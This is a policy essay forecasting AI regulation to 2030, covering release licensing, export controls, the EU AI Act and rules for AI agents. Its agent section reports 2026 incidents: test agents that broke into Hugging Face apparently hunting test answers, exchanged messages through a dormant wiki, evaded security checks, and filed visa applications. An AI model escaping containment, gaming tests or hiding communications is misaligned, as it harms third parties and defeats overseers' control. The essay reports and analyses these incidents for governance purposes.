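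China's system comes closest to a licence, but it mainly checks content. Clingendael's *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026) points to the requirement that AI-generated content reflect "socialist core values". Under national guidance, developers test a model with at least 2,000 questions on subjects such as subversion, discrimination and infringement of rights. A model could pass this test and still be very capable of hacking into a bank's computer systems.

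### What Washington did in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced models. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order asked the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to set a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Developers may give the government early access to models above the benchmark. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the order disclaims any authority to license models.

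Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence anyway before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the Mythos and Fable models. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards, exposing the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 licence requirement. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

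The legal basis for the letter was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies since 2009 that remote access to software is not an export. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that legislators thought the department had no power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the models stayed offline for more than two weeks without a court ruling on the letter, and another developer limited its next launch to a small group of partners at the government's request.

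The administration finished its voluntary framework in August and kept it secret. Three people familiar with the policy said it would not cover open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) calls the result a de facto licensing system and says that outsiders cannot tell, among other things, which models it covers.

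In late September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed further commitments at the White House. President Trump called them "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no way to enforce them. In December the companies agreed to deadlines of 31 December for hiring external auditors and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards for safety controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

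Congress has passed nothing yet, and Duball reports that the president opposes federal legislation, but the proposals have become much stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before every release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor, would put government testers inside the companies, though most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

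### How one jurisdiction's rule spreads

A large market can impose its rules on foreign companies that want to sell there. The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that offers a model in Europe, wherever the company is based, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the code of practice. But companies can also keep products out of a market. Meta refused to sign, and it had already excluded people and companies based in the EU from the licence for its Llama models that handle images as well as text. Smaller markets have less influence, and a fine of $20,000 won't persuade a large American developer to redesign anything for South Korea.

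Rules also spread when a company finds it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere. A developer usually trains one main version of a model and tests it once, so it can easily reuse a risk report written for EU regulators in California. Anthropic's shutdown in June is an extreme example, since it extended a rule about foreigners to Americans. Dutch users had no say and no way to appeal, as state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament.

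China's content rules spread abroad in a similar way, because Chinese developers train models to avoid certain subjects before publishing them. But other developers can sometimes undo that training. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that the original refused, and published the new version. A company can maintain a company-wide standard much more reliably for a model on its own servers than for one that others can modify.

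Legislators also copy each other. New York's final law follows California's closely, and South Korea chose the same compute threshold as President Biden's revoked order. But Japan passed an AI law in 2025 with no penalties, and Washington has tried to stop the states from setting the model for others. A House draft in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft in September would also have overridden them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would displace a stronger state law, so California's rules look safer than they did in the summer.

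For closed models, company-wide compliance is the mechanism best supported by evidence of the three. Copying has so far spread disclosure rules and thresholds much more than powers to stop a release.

### Why open weights differ from lunar ice

If Luxembourg licenses an ice mine on the Moon, Brazil can still refuse to recognise the company's title or admit its cargo. Other countries have much less control over an open-weight release once one government allows it, because people everywhere can obtain the model and a later ban elsewhere doesn't remove existing copies.

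Qwen 3.8 27B, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a good test case for rules on model release. It has about 27 billion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they take up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The programmer Simon Willison was running the model on a laptop by early November (Willison 2026).

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments a model learns from. Alibaba trained an earlier generation, Qwen3, on about 36 trillion tokens. If it used the same amount here, the total would be 6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion, or about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below every threshold in the table, and each government would have had little to work with:

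- China could have stopped Alibaba before publication, but its filing rule covers services offered to the public in China, not files posted for download.
- The EU could require a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. It would have no automatic reason to demand risk tests.
- California, New York and South Korea would have no frontier-model duties to enforce.
- The United States reportedly exempts open weights from its voluntary review, and its export controls generally don't reach published information.

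If researchers then found the model unusually good at designing malware, the Commission could designate it as a systemic risk and order Alibaba to withdraw it. The main download sites would probably cooperate, but Willison's copy would still work, and so would any copy a criminal had saved.

The most permissive country with a capable developer sets the rule for everyone on releasing open weights, but the strictest government with power over the developer can set the rule for closed models, as happened in June.

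The problem is limited partly because the largest open-weight models are far too big to run on a laptop. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, so most users would rent it from a cloud company that a government can regulate. Open models have also trailed the best closed ones. If the American lead over Chinese laboratories is about nine months, as Parekh estimates, a rule that covers only closed models still gives defenders some months to fix the weaknesses that the new models can find.

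### The AI Opportunity Statement

The United States could have settled these questions in favour of free release through the coalition that signed the AI Opportunity Statement, which the State Department published alongside its Pax Silica summit in June 2026. The 35 signatories include Bahrain, which was not a member of Pax Silica, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

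MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the declaration as a commitment to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations". The full text, in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is milder. The signatories "support" policies that advance innovation and "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which people can "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems". They do not reject strict regulation, compare it with other policies or promise to repeal any law. A signatory could still require months of safety tests and argue that the tests make AI trusted.

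The signatories did not address who may stop a release. They addressed open weights indirectly, by saying they intend to advance trusted models "including both open and closed-source models". A signatory would find it awkward to ban open weights but could still require developers to test them before release.

The statement therefore records a shared attitude to regulation but no coalition position on any of the three open questions. The Artemis Accords signatories, by contrast, affirmed a particular reading of a disputed clause. A comparable step here would have been to affirm that governments should not require approval before a model is released. The State Department either didn't seek such a commitment or couldn't get it.

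The department seems to want more from its partners than they agreed to when they signed. In August Reuters reported on a draft letter telling the 35 countries that they could not also join China's AI framework, which Kazakhstan had joined. *Pax Silica: US tells 35 countries to pick a side on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the letter as saying, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The letter is about loyalty, and the reported passages don't mention testing.

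Some US partners have since moved in the opposite direction, towards regulation. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to consider a new body to set standards and verify compliance. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists Australia, the Netherlands and Singapore, all Pax Silica members, among the signatories. The call is clearer on regulation than the AI Opportunity Statement, but it is also non-binding and doesn't name the tests. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, and most leading developers are based in those countries.

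### The forecast for 2030

Five outcomes cover the gap, all judged on 31 December 2030:

- Matching national rules: at least three of the United States, China, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India legally require developers to test their most advanced models for severe risks, such as cyberattacks, before release.
- A coalition standard: at least five states, not all in the EU, have published a text open to others that specifies which tests must precede a release.
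- American blocking power: a federal statute lets the US government stop the release of a dangerous model.
- Approval for open weights: the United States, China or the EU legally requires government approval before a company publishes the weights of some advanced models.
- A binding rule that includes the United States and China on testing or stopping releases.

The earlier treaty cases give starting odds of 0.75 for matching national rules. The EU already qualifies, and South Korea would if it clearly required its risk assessment before release. Together, these justify a multiplier of 1.5. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 justify another multiplier of 1.5. Resistance in Washington and the lack of such laws in Britain, Japan and India lower the odds by a fifth. The final odds are 0.75 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.35, a probability of about 57 per cent.

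A coalition standard starts at odds of 1.33. The September call gives negotiators a group and a purpose, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. The absence of the two leading AI powers halves them, and a multiplier of 0.6 allows for how quickly tests go out of date. The final odds are 0.6, a probability of 38 per cent.

Democrats take over the US Congress in January 2027, but a bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority to override a veto. The chance of a blocking statute before he leaves office in January 2029 is perhaps 20 per cent. If none has passed by then, the chance in the next two years might be 30 per cent. The overall chance by January 2031 is therefore about 44 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3).

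The chance of a rule on open weights might be 20 per cent in the United States, 20 per cent in China and 8 per cent in the EU. If these chances were independent, the chance of at least one such rule would be about 41 per cent, but the same dangerous model would alarm all three governments, so 35 per cent is more reasonable.

| Outcome by the end of 2030 | Starting estimate | Judgement after adjustment |
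|---|---|---|
| Testing before release required in three major jurisdictions | 43% | 57% |
| A coalition standard for tests among at least five states | 57% | 38% |
| A US statute with power to block a release | None from the earlier cases | 44% |
| Government approval for some open-weight releases | None from the earlier cases | 35% |
| A binding rule that includes the United States and China | At most 25% | 2% |

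The forecast probability of a binding rule on model release is 2 per cent, the same as for a limit on training, because both would restrain companies that the two governments want to help.

An open-weight model with the hacking capabilities that led to the June letter would change these estimates most. It would expose the exemption in the American framework and might raise the open-weight estimate above 50 per cent. That estimate should also rise if Beijing told a Chinese laboratory to hold back such a model, even if no law followed immediately. The estimate for a blocking statute would rise if SAFE or MONITOR gained more Republican sponsors. It would fall if President Trump publicly promised to veto the bills.

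The coalition estimate depends partly on Britain. Stanciuc reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. If a draft of that agreement listed tests, a coalition standard would become more likely than not. Access to models could also become an incentive, as lunar missions were for the Artemis Accords. At their June summit, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models (techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026)). If Washington made matching tests a condition of entry, governments would have a practical reason to adopt them.

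The best objection to this forecast is that it counts laws, while the most effective release control of 2026 was not based on a release law. Two models went offline worldwide because of one letter, and another developer limited its launch because it was asked to. Chinese officials can presumably make such requests too. If this continues, the United States could control every major closed release in 2030 without any of the five outcomes coming true.

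That is a fair criticism of the forecast as a measure of who has power over AI companies. But other countries would find an informal control hard to adopt, since they can't copy a framework they haven't read. The next president could also drop it without a vote, and it works only on companies that want to stay on good terms with the government. Readers who care more about control than about law could add a sixth question on whether a leading American developer delays or limits a release at the government's request during 2030. A reasonable estimate is 70 per cent.

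## Forecasting rules on AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, without being told to. International agreements don't settle who is responsible for an agent that does this, whether a government owes anything to a foreign victim, or when anyone has to report it. The Council of Europe's convention exempts most research, and the incident channel between the United States and China has no definition of an incident.

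Legislatures filled the gap on space resources by passing new laws, but on AI agents, regulators and prosecutors have acted first, using laws that predate any such break-in.

### State responsibility in space and online

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. Under a separate treaty, the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches an object must also pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. After the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union paid 3 million.

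No treaty makes governments responsible for the conduct of private AI companies. Under the general rules of international law, a government answers for private conduct mainly when it directed or controlled that conduct. It also has a duty of care not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states. The International Court of Justice applied this duty in 1949, when it held Albania responsible for mines that damaged British warships in the Corfu Channel. If an American company's agents took over a German website, Germany would probably have to show that American officials knew, or should have known, and failed to act. The United States could respond that it learned of the takeover only when everyone else did.

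Copying Article VI would be difficult. A rocket has an obvious launching state, but several states can plausibly be responsible for an AI agent. If a criminal in Brazil ran a Chinese open-weight model on a rented server in Ireland and it attacked a hospital in Kenya, China, Brazil and Ireland could each say that one of the others should have supervised it. Article VI was also easier to accept in 1967, because governments did nearly everything in space themselves. A similar rule for AI would now make the United States responsible for what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do.

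### The incidents of 2026

| Developer and date | What its agents did | Who was affected | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, spring | Used a dormant German-language wiki for two months to exchange messages | The wiki | Outside researchers found it |
| OpenAI, July | Broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test | Hugging Face, including five customer datasets | Hugging Face reported a breach, then OpenAI identified its agents |
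| Anthropic, disclosed in summer | Entered outside systems during tests | Three organisations | Anthropic disclosed it |
| Anthropic, May and August | Submitted 20 visa applications through a public form | US State Department | Anthropic told the department |

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They were apparently looking for the answers to their test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also reached other companies' systems and that OpenAI had missed several earlier warning signs.

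The known harm is small. Nobody was hurt, and the State Department processed none of the visa applications. But outsiders know about only some of the incidents. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 tests, and had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

### The dispute over the AI Act's research exemption

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for documents, found what they volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January.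 Officially, it was still reading the companies' replies.

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one it never released (The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). Küsters therefore thinks the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules (*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*).

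The Commission could respond in several ways, some stronger than others. It could argue that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the agents did reach the real world. But the Act defines such testing as something a developer does to gather data outside the laboratory, and OpenAI didn't plan for the agents to escape.

The Commission also told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. The Act's preamble gives this some support, because it exempts purely internal uses from the duties on models only if those uses are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect the rights of people in the EU. A laboratory that relies on an unreleased model to build its products might not qualify for this exemption, although running a test is further removed from selling a product.

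A third argument relies on Article 55, which requires providers of the largest models to assess risks from "development" as well as from sale and use. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But these duties apply to providers of models on the market, which raises the first question again.

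The Commission would probably be safest basing a decision on GPT-5.6 Sol, the second model involved, which The Next Web calls OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, its provider had duties regardless of the other model's status. But such a decision would leave the main gap open, because a company could avoid those duties by testing only unreleased models.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Commission's plan to decide case by case was "not enough for legal certainty", and wants the law changed if the exemption does cover escaped agents. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that academics who post their models and code online alongside a paper may lose the exemption. A university could then have duties for a small published model while a company had none for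 a far more capable one it kept private.

Even a successful case might change little. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex, says fines are the most the AI Office can impose. The Act does let the Commission order a model off the market, but such an order would have no effect on a model that was never on the market. Fines are also politically risky, since President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google in July.

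### How American authorities are using older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and relies on two old legal ideas, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). They are the state's ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and public nuisance, which courts developed for problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers. A public nuisance must interfere with rights that a community shares, and Hugging Face is a single company, so Bonta has to argue that OpenAI's way of working endangers the wider public.

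California's suit against OpenAI seeks penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each per defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts can instead count each misled consumer separately, which would make the total much larger. More importantly, the state wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI works, and such an order could amount to a safety rule written by a judge. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

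The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also relying on consumer protection. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy and marketing (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive conduct without a new AI law. But whether conduct is deceptive depends on what the company has promised, so a developer could reduce its exposure by promising less.

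The White House took a more direct approach on 9 October, when its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, announced that all AI companies must immediately report and fix incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa applications prompted the announcement. The force called reporting a national security obligation but named no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Ten days earlier, the vice president had praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

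These efforts conflict. OpenAI's admissions to investigators are now evidence in a lawsuit, which gives other companies a reason to admit less. Tim Laseter, a business professor quoted in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), warned in July that badly designed rules could discourage voluntary reports. The task force may agree, since it has urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. It can't bind a state attorney general, though.

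### Which incidents would anyone have to report?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident", and all three define the term identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds that the Hugging Face breach may not qualify. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The fourth applies only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and does so in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to meet. They also object that officials would often need a report to find out whether one was required.

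In Europe, companies that signed the code of practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The hijacking of the German wiki fits neither category well, because the agents stole nothing and did no measurable damage. OpenAI reported it anyway, but the Commission wouldn't say when (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

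| Rule or definition | Hugging Face | German wiki | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Doubtful | Probably not | Probably not |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, if the Act covers the test | Reported, but no clear deadline | Probably not |
| US task force directive | Apparently | Apparently | Yes |
| OECD definition of an incident | Yes, according to its monitor | Perhaps only a hazard | Perhaps only a hazard |

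The OECD's monitor counted the breach because it disrupted infrastructure, but AI writes the monitor's labels, and they are not the OECD's official view. The American directive is the broadest rule in the table and the only one with no stated penalty.

### Guidance, protocols and joint tests

Several governments have begun to write voluntary guidance for AI agents. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked companies how to secure agents, and the next month it launched an initiative on agent standards. NIST has also proposed a project on agent identity and permissions that would let organisations tell which agent acted and on whose authority.

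Singapore published a governance framework for agents in the same month as the American request. It advises companies to limit what an agent can access before deploying it, to make particular people accountable for its actions, to test and monitor it, and to train its users. The framework is more specific about responsibility than anything in the international texts. But Singapore wrote it mainly for businesses that deploy agents, so it is less useful for a developer's internal tests, where the 2026 incidents began.

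Companies have written their own technical rules. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in 2024 as a common way to connect AI models to tools and data, and Google followed in 2025 with Agent2Agent, which lets agents pass tasks to each other. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit, now hosts both as open-source projects.

In July 2025 a network of national AI institutes, whose members include Britain, Singapore, Japan, South Korea and the EU but not China, ran its first joint exercise on testing agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The aim was to learn how to test agents consistently across languages and countries, not to approve or reject models.

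### Could technical standards come first?

Standards have some advantages over treaties. Companies need a shared format before their agents can work together, and they can adopt a protocol across borders without any government's consent. A few firms run the cloud services that most capable agents depend on. If those firms refused to serve unidentified agents, they would create a private chokepoint.

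A voluntary standard can also become law. In 2004 the big payment card companies issued a joint security standard for businesses that handle card data, and enforced it through their contracts. Five years later Nevada wrote it into a statute. NIST's recommendations could gain legal force in a similar way if a California judge considered them when deciding whether OpenAI had been negligent.

But the existing protocols deal with agents that ask for access, and the agents that entered Hugging Face did so without asking. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. There was no agreed standard for containing an agent under test, and the companies with the most relevant experience have commercial and security reasons to keep the details private.

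Before most governments legislate, standards will probably settle how AI agents identify themselves, what permissions they carry and what records they keep. Standards are unlikely to settle who compensates a foreign victim or which government must warn another, because a standards committee can't create those duties.

### How Washington and Beijing may define an incident

Both countries are used to defining incidents by the damage they do. The American state laws mostly work this way. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, and it grades incidents by measures such as economic loss and the number of people affected. Both governments also have a reason to leave out failed tests, because reporting them could reveal what an unreleased model can do. A low threshold would also produce many alerts, given that there were more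 than 80 alleged incidents at one company.

The most likely definition is therefore a short description, or list of examples, of humans losing control of an AI system in a way that seriously threatens the other country. The chance that the two governments publish any shared threshold by the end of 2030 remains about 35 per cent. If they do, there is perhaps a 70 per cent chance that it would cover an agent that breaks into important systems in the other country without human instruction, which makes the overall chance about 25 per cent. The chance that a published threshold would cover an escape confined to the developer's own country is only about 15 per cent.

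Even if that definition were clear and agreed, it would not have required a message to Beijing about the best-known incident so far, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, another American company.

### The forecast

These outcomes resolve on 31 December 2030:

- Reporting before release: at least three of the United States, China, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India have a nationwide legal duty on developers to report serious incidents involving models they have not released.
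- Coalition guidance: at least five states, not all in the EU, have agreed on a text, open to others, that sets out safeguards for testing or running agents.
- A shared standard: at least three of the same seven jurisdictions refer to the same technical standard for agents in a law, regulation or rule on government purchases.
- The exemption: the Commission has formally decided that the AI Act covers an incident that began in a company's internal testing.
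- State responsibility: a binding agreement makes the United States or China answer for harm that its companies' agents do abroad.

The earlier cases give odds of 0.75 for reporting before release. The incidents justify doubling these odds. The doubt over the AI Act then lowers them by a quarter, and the American reliance on a directive without penalties lowers them by another quarter. The final odds are 0.75 × 2 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.84, a probability of 46 per cent. This must be lower than the 65 per cent for incident reporting in general, because a law that covers only released models would count towards that forecast but not towards this one.

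The starting odds for coalition guidance are 1.33. Security agencies from 18 countries endorsed joint guidelines for building AI systems in 2023, which shows that governments accept such guidance easily, so a multiplier of 2 is fair. Agencies often publish this guidance without inviting others to join, which lowers the odds by a fifth. The final odds are 2.13, a probability of 68 per cent.

The shared standard has no counterpart in the treaty cases. Governments that buy agents will need a standard to put in their contracts, but they may choose different ones, so 45 per cent is a rough guess. For the exemption, there is perhaps an 80 per cent chance that the Commission opens a formal case and a 60 per cent chance that such a case leads to a decision against the exemption in time, which gives 48 per cent. An EU court could still overturn that decision.

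The chance of an agreement on state responsibility might be 5 per cent after a grave cross-border emergency and 0.5 per cent without one. If the chance of such an emergency is 25 per cent, as before, the overall chance of an agreement is about 2 per cent.

| Outcome by the end of 2030 | Starting estimate | Judgement after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of incidents before release in three major jurisdictions | 43% | 46% |
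| Coalition guidance on agents among at least five states | 57% | 68% |
| A shared technical standard in three jurisdictions' rules | None from the earlier cases | 45% |
| A Commission decision that the AI Act covers internal tests | None from the earlier cases | 48% |
| State responsibility for private agents, binding the US or China | At most 25% | 2% |

The first sign to watch for is whether the Commission opens its cases, and whether it bases them on Sol or on the unreleased model. A case based on the unreleased model would be riskier but would settle more questions. In the United States, the task force started work in October with a 120-day deadline, so early 2027 should show whether its directive gets a legal basis and penalties. If it does, the first estimate should rise to about 55 per cent. OpenAI has also promised its own framework for disclosing incidents. If that framework sets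 a threshold for incidents that do no damage, it could become the model for others, much as the exporters' list did in the nuclear case.

An escape by a Chinese company's agent into American systems, or the reverse, would matter more to the US-China definition than any of these, because each government would then know what it would have wanted the other to tell it.

Much of this forecast assumes that agents need rules of their own, but they may not. Hacking laws, contracts and ordinary negligence claims already apply to companies that let their software damage others' property. Courts adapted existing law to cars and aircraft without waiting for a treaty, and Bonta's suit may show that they can do the same for agents. If so, legislators will feel less pressure to act, and the reporting estimate is too high.

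The argument works best when the victim knows who did the damage and can sue them in a court whose judgment can be enforced against them. Hugging Face and OpenAI could deal with each other under American law. A hospital in Kenya would find it much harder to sue an anonymous person running a downloaded model. Criminal hacking laws usually require intent, which is difficult to show when nobody told the agent to break in. Ordinary law may well settle who pays in the cases that reach a court, but a victim can't sue over an intrusion it hasn't noticed, and ordinary law doesn't oblige the developer to report one.
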